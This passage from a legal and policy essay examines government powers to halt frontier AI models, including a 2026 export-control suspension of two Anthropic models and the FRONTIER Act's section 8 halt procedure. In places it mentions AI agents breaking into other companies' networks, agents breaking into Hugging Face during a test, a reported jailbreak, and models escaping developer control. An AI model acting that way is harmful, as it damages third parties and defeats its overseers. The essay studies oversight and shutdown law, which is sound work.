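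The same penalty can also affect companies differently. A fine of $1 million a day would not deter a developer that earns $16 million a day from the halted model, but it would force the hospital to obey immediately, even if its lawyers were sure the order was unlawful. A judge's order would work better against the developer, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt and raise the fine until the company complies. The hospital would benefit more from a rule that pauses penalties while a court hears a good-faith objection.

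### Stopping the developer, the hospital and the shop

The government would have its strongest case for halting the frontier developer's model before a hearing if the model's agents were breaking into other companies' networks and the developer could not stop them. The harm would be under way, the victims' logs would provide reliable evidence, and a week's delay could multiply the damage. Even then, the regulator should consider cutting off only the agents' internet access. If the regulator objected to what the model tells people, the rules on prior restraint would also apply.

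At the hospital, a halt could hurt the patients the regulator wanted to protect. Suppose that without the model, every head scan waits 60 minutes for a radiologist. With it, flagged scans wait 10 minutes and the rest wait 65. When the model flags 90% of bleeds, patients with bleeds wait about 16 minutes on average. After the hospital installs a new scanner, the model flags only half of them, and the average wait rises to about 38 minutes. That is a serious failure, but switching the model off would raise the average to 60 minutes. On these figures, a halt would shorten the average wait for patients with bleeds only if the model flagged fewer than about 9% of them.

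The calculation leaves out the danger that radiologists who trust the model may read unflagged scans less carefully, so a bleed the model misses could go undiagnosed. A regulator that suspects this should warn the radiologists at once and have the hospital restore the old scanner settings while it investigates. If the fault lies in the software itself, the FDA can already act against the vendor without alleging a violation, provided it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious injury or death. It then orders the vendor to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and it must offer the vendor a hearing within ten days.

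Stopping the bicycle shop's chatbot would harm almost nobody, since customers could email instead, but there would also be little danger in letting it run. If it promised refunds that the shop does not give, a regulator could write to the owner or go to court. *Ewing* suggests that Congress could treat misleading chatbots as urgent, but officials would still need a statute and would still have to give the shop a prompt hearing.

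If the shop loses its chatbot, the more likely cause is that the government has halted the frontier model behind it. Due process would probably not entitle the shop to a hearing in that case. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials decided that a nursing home no longer met the standards for Medicare and Medicaid payments, and elderly residents who would have to move asked for a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. The hospital's patients and the frontier developer's other customers would face the same obstacle.

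A judge deciding whether to suspend a halt considers the public interest, which includes harm to people who depend on the system. They may be few but face serious harm. If 30 million people use the frontier model and one in 10,000 relies on it for a task whose interruption could injure somebody, such as translating for patients in a clinic, that is 3,000 people, and the developer may not know who they are.

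A halt statute could require officials, before halting a model, to ask the developer what it knows about users who depend on it and to record why a narrower order would not be enough. If the danger allows, the order could give clinics and emergency services 72 hours to switch to another system. In a fast-moving attack, officials may have to stop the model for everyone. The five-day ruling would then be the first chance for anyone to speak for the people the halt had left without help.

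## The 2026 halt of two Anthropic models and the proposed halt powers

The government has once forced a company to take frontier models offline, using export controls rather than a safety statute or a court order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had no formal hearing beforehand, and no outside official ever had to rule on the order. A bill that reached the House in July would create a proper procedure for such halts, but the procedure would be slow and would keep judges out for the first weeks.

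### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending computer systems. American and British officials had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

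At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

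The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official told reporters that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found the jailbreak.

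Anthropic gave a different account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that if officials recalled models over findings that small, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic did not object to a halt power itself, but wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

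Lutnick gave yet another reason in his letter, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. This reason determined which legal power he could use.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

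Officials give such notice in private "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent these fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. A letter about every foreigner was new, and it did not match a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries.

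The bigger doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone releases the technology itself. A Fable customer gets replies to questions but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

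The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

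Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible than most critics do. He suggests that some of the model's replies could be controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to build hacking tools. But that would justify blocking every reply only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The order was probably easiest to justify for foreign employees who could handle the weights, and hardest to justify for a customer in Toronto who wanted help with a contract.

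### What the evidence showed

The government has not published the evaluation behind the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the department, does such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

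Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its own tests, three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order protected very little, because foreign users could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government never published anything that contradicted it.

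In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four members of Congress who questioned the order's legal basis on 18 June also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. Much the same questions arise under the Constitution about any halt that comes before a hearing.

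### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks but reserved the right to change the terms. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. According to the German broadcaster DW, he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

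Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, lend staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

Those promises include much of what a regulator would otherwise need a subpoena, a warrant or a statute to get. Anthropic made them while the government was keeping its newest products off the market, so a court might have to decide how voluntary they were. The company would probably have agreed to some of them anyway, since it had worked with federal testers for nearly two years. The episode also changed every other developer's position. Testing models before release is voluntary under President Trump's June order, but Kessler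 told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Critics saw the halt as coercive. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, objected that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, using a mechanism meant for foreign adversaries. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. The government's defence is that it had a credible warning about a hacking tool, had asked the company to act, and had no faster power to use.

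### Why a lawsuit would have been difficult

The Sacketts could challenge their wetland order at once because the Administrative Procedure Act allowed it. Export-control law largely removes that option. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, agency hearings and court review, with exceptions mainly for penalties.

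That leaves a company able to argue either that the government violated the Constitution or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the power that Congress gave them. The second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, the department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow restrictions based on human rights. The D.C. Circuit (2022) held that the company had to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit, and that it probably could not. A company fighting the June order would therefore need to show more than that treating an answer to a question as a "release" strains the word.

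A due process claim would be difficult because the order restricted foreign trade. The Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The order did not mention American customers, so the government could say that Anthropic lost them because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. Anthropic could answer that the letter took effect immediately and that it had no other way to obey. A court that considered the order's practical effects would see a nationwide halt, but it would not be obliged to consider them.

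Retaliation might have been a stronger argument. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated when the controls arrived. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and Amazon's report gave Lutnick a reason for the controls unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

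Anthropic did not sue over the controls, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did on 23 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company, which had employees in Canada, argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and that a model's output is "informational material", which another law protects from some trade restrictions. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts normally dismiss a request to block an order that no longer exists, unless the government is likely to repeat it. Kessler's remark about tools at his disposal would help a customer argue that a repeat is likely.

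### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Five weeks after the letter to Lutnick, one of its signatories, the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill was drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Section 8 of the text the U.S. House received would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, the model's release, or its use inside the company. The Secretary could halt all of this or only part, such as one function or one group of users.

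To issue an order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's control.

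The bill sets a high threshold for harm but a loose test for urgency. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself need not be imminent. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. Congress could fix section 8 by borrowing the strip-mining law's definition of imminent danger.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. In that case the chance to fix it comes promptly afterwards. The order takes effect on delivery, and this is the longest timetable that follows:

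| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must obey it |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to notify Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer applied on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | Deadline for a judge to set a schedule, if the developer sues over a final order on day 45 |
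| 135 | A final order from day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten this by applying for a hearing sooner. The provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing, so if the developer applies on day 1, the decision comes by day 31 and the order ends by day 38 unless a final order follows. The Secretary cannot issue a final order after the provisional one lapses, and cannot issue a new provisional order on the same facts. This prevents endless renewals, which would otherwise be the easiest way to abuse the power. But the Secretary may renew a final order any number of times, for 90 days at a time, by making a new finding for each renewal.

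The hearing rules require the government to give the developer all the information it relied on and to prove that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary issues the order, decides whether it was justified, and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. The bill has no separate board like the one that reviews emergency aviation orders, and nothing like the grand jury in *Mallen*.

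Section 8 offers a possible substitute. If an independent verification organisation finds that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. An order issued after such a referral would be much easier to defend than one issued after a telephone call from a competitor. However, the bill does not require a referral before an order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Under Secretary has no veto.

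### Six weeks without a judge

No court may review or suspend a provisional order before a final order exists. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must hear the case quickly but may overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The developer may therefore have to wait up to 45 days before any judge considers whether the danger was real. If the provisional order lapses without a final order, the text provides no way to challenge it in court.

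The one exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to argue that Congress may not postpone review for so long. It is poorly suited to a claim that the Secretary halted a particular model because its maker had criticised the president. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), about a dismissed intelligence officer, the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had clearly said so. A court would probably rely on that case to allow a retaliation claim, but Congress should not leave developers to depend on it.

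Suppose the invented frontier developer received a provisional order and believed it was baseless. If it obeyed for 45 days, it would lose about $740 million in revenue. If it defied the order for that long, it could owe up to $10 million a day, or $450 million in total, so defiance would cost less financially. The bill deters defiance mainly through prison terms of up to ten years for people who wilfully violate an order, and through injunctions that a judge must grant as soon as the government shows a violation.

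This would require the judge to enforce an order that no court had been allowed to examine, and might require a jury to convict someone for disobeying it. Money alone would not raise that problem. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who could not contest wartime price rules at trial but could have challenged them earlier in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), it required some meaningful review of an agency's decision before a criminal conviction could depend on it. A prosecution for defying a provisional order that lapsed without a final order would be hard to reconcile with either case.

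The simplest amendment would let the developer ask a judge from the first day to suspend a provisional order. The order would stay in force until the judge ruled. The government would argue that judges cannot assess a dangerous model in an afternoon, but judges already rule on temporary restraining orders that quickly, and they could limit their review to whether the Secretary had some reliable evidence.

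### The June order under section 8

The table compares the June order with the two kinds of order in section 8 and with the features courts have favoured in due process cases on emergency halts.

| | June directive | Provisional order | Final order | What the cases favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence gets the models | Preliminary view that catastrophic risk is imminent | Written finding of the same risk | Harm likely before anyone can fix the problem |
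| Evidence | No details in the letter, according to Anthropic | Preliminary basis, with no technical assessment required | Facts and reasons, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods | A reliable source outside the deciding office |
| Notice | About 90 minutes to comply | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | Follows a provisional order | At least a telephone call |
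| Hearing | None required | Decision within 30 days of an application | Comes after that decision, if the developer applied | A ruling within days |
| Time limit | None | 45 days | 90 days, renewable | Short and fixed |
| Court review | Constitutional claims and clear excess of power | Challenges to section 8 or the Secretary's authority | Ordinary review in Washington | Before penalties become ruinous |

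Lutnick's letter would not have met section 8's requirements. The section would have required the Secretary to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the order, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Congress would have had a copy by 15 June, three days before four members wrote to ask what was happening.

Whether the trigger was met depends on whose account is right, because a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon work could qualify, while one that found minor flaws almost certainly could not. It is unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's best point, that other public models could do the same. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But the bill's separate exception for public information covers only information also available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

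Section 8 would have helped least with speed. The affair lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had applied for a hearing on the first night, the Secretary could have taken until day 30 to decide, and no judge could have heard the merits before then. Negotiation would still have been the quickest way to end the halt, and Anthropic would have negotiated from much the same weak position.

The government might also have avoided section 8. The bill makes that section the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. He would say that he could still use export controls for that purpose, and Anthropic would answer that helping a foreign army to hack is the same catastrophic risk. Congress could settle the argument by making the clause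 depend on an order's effect rather than its stated ground, with a narrow exception for exports to named countries or buyers.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bipartisan House bill, would require AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. A duty to build a switch is a general rule, so it needs no hearing for each company, but an order to use the switch requires one. Anthropic already had a switch in June, when it turned off two models within hours, but it could not cut off some users without cutting off the rest. A law requiring developers to be able to block a single function or group of customers would make narrow halt orders possible, so the hospital or the bicycle shop could keep using a model when the danger lay elsewhere. A switch would not work on a model whose weights the developer had already published.

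The bill exempts red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This is sensible, because companies would have a reason to test less if anything their testers found could lead to a shutdown. The exemption still needs careful limits, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The penalty is $20 million a day, twice the figure in section 8. Over 45 days it would total $900 million, which, unlike section 8's fine, is more than the hypothetical developer earned by keeping its model on sale.

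The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on 19 November, would combine resident government evaluators with a power to block dangerous models. These evaluators could supply better evidence than the June letter contained, and could confirm within hours that a fix worked. But the officials who recommend a halt should not also judge it, so the bill will need a decision-maker outside the evaluators' chain of command.

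California's recommendations of 18 November include a state power to shut models down. This power would be subject to the same due process rules as a federal halt. The FRONTIER Act might not preempt it, because the Act's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and the state laws it overrides concern disclosure, auditing and incident reports. Preemption would be much more likely if a state halted a model because its developer had failed an audit. A developer could also argue that a state shutdown unduly burdens interstate commerce if it takes the model offline everywhere, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, wherever they were raised.

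Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that there be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. Requiring an outside assessment first would fix the main defect of the June order. The waiting period would work like a general rule if a published test defined "much stronger".

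Opponents doubt that officials should have such powers at all. Sacks made sure the June executive order did not create a licensing regime, which he thought would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Neither objection fully answers Rozenshtein's argument that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process. After June, the government already had the power in practice to halt a model, and a statute could limit that power as well as confirm it.

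The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may still change the July text. In August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Under Section 8, a halt extends by default to modified versions of the model, so if the bicycle shop's supplier had adapted the frontier developer's model for its chatbot, that version would stop too. The section does not require the Secretary to consider who depends on a model before halting it.
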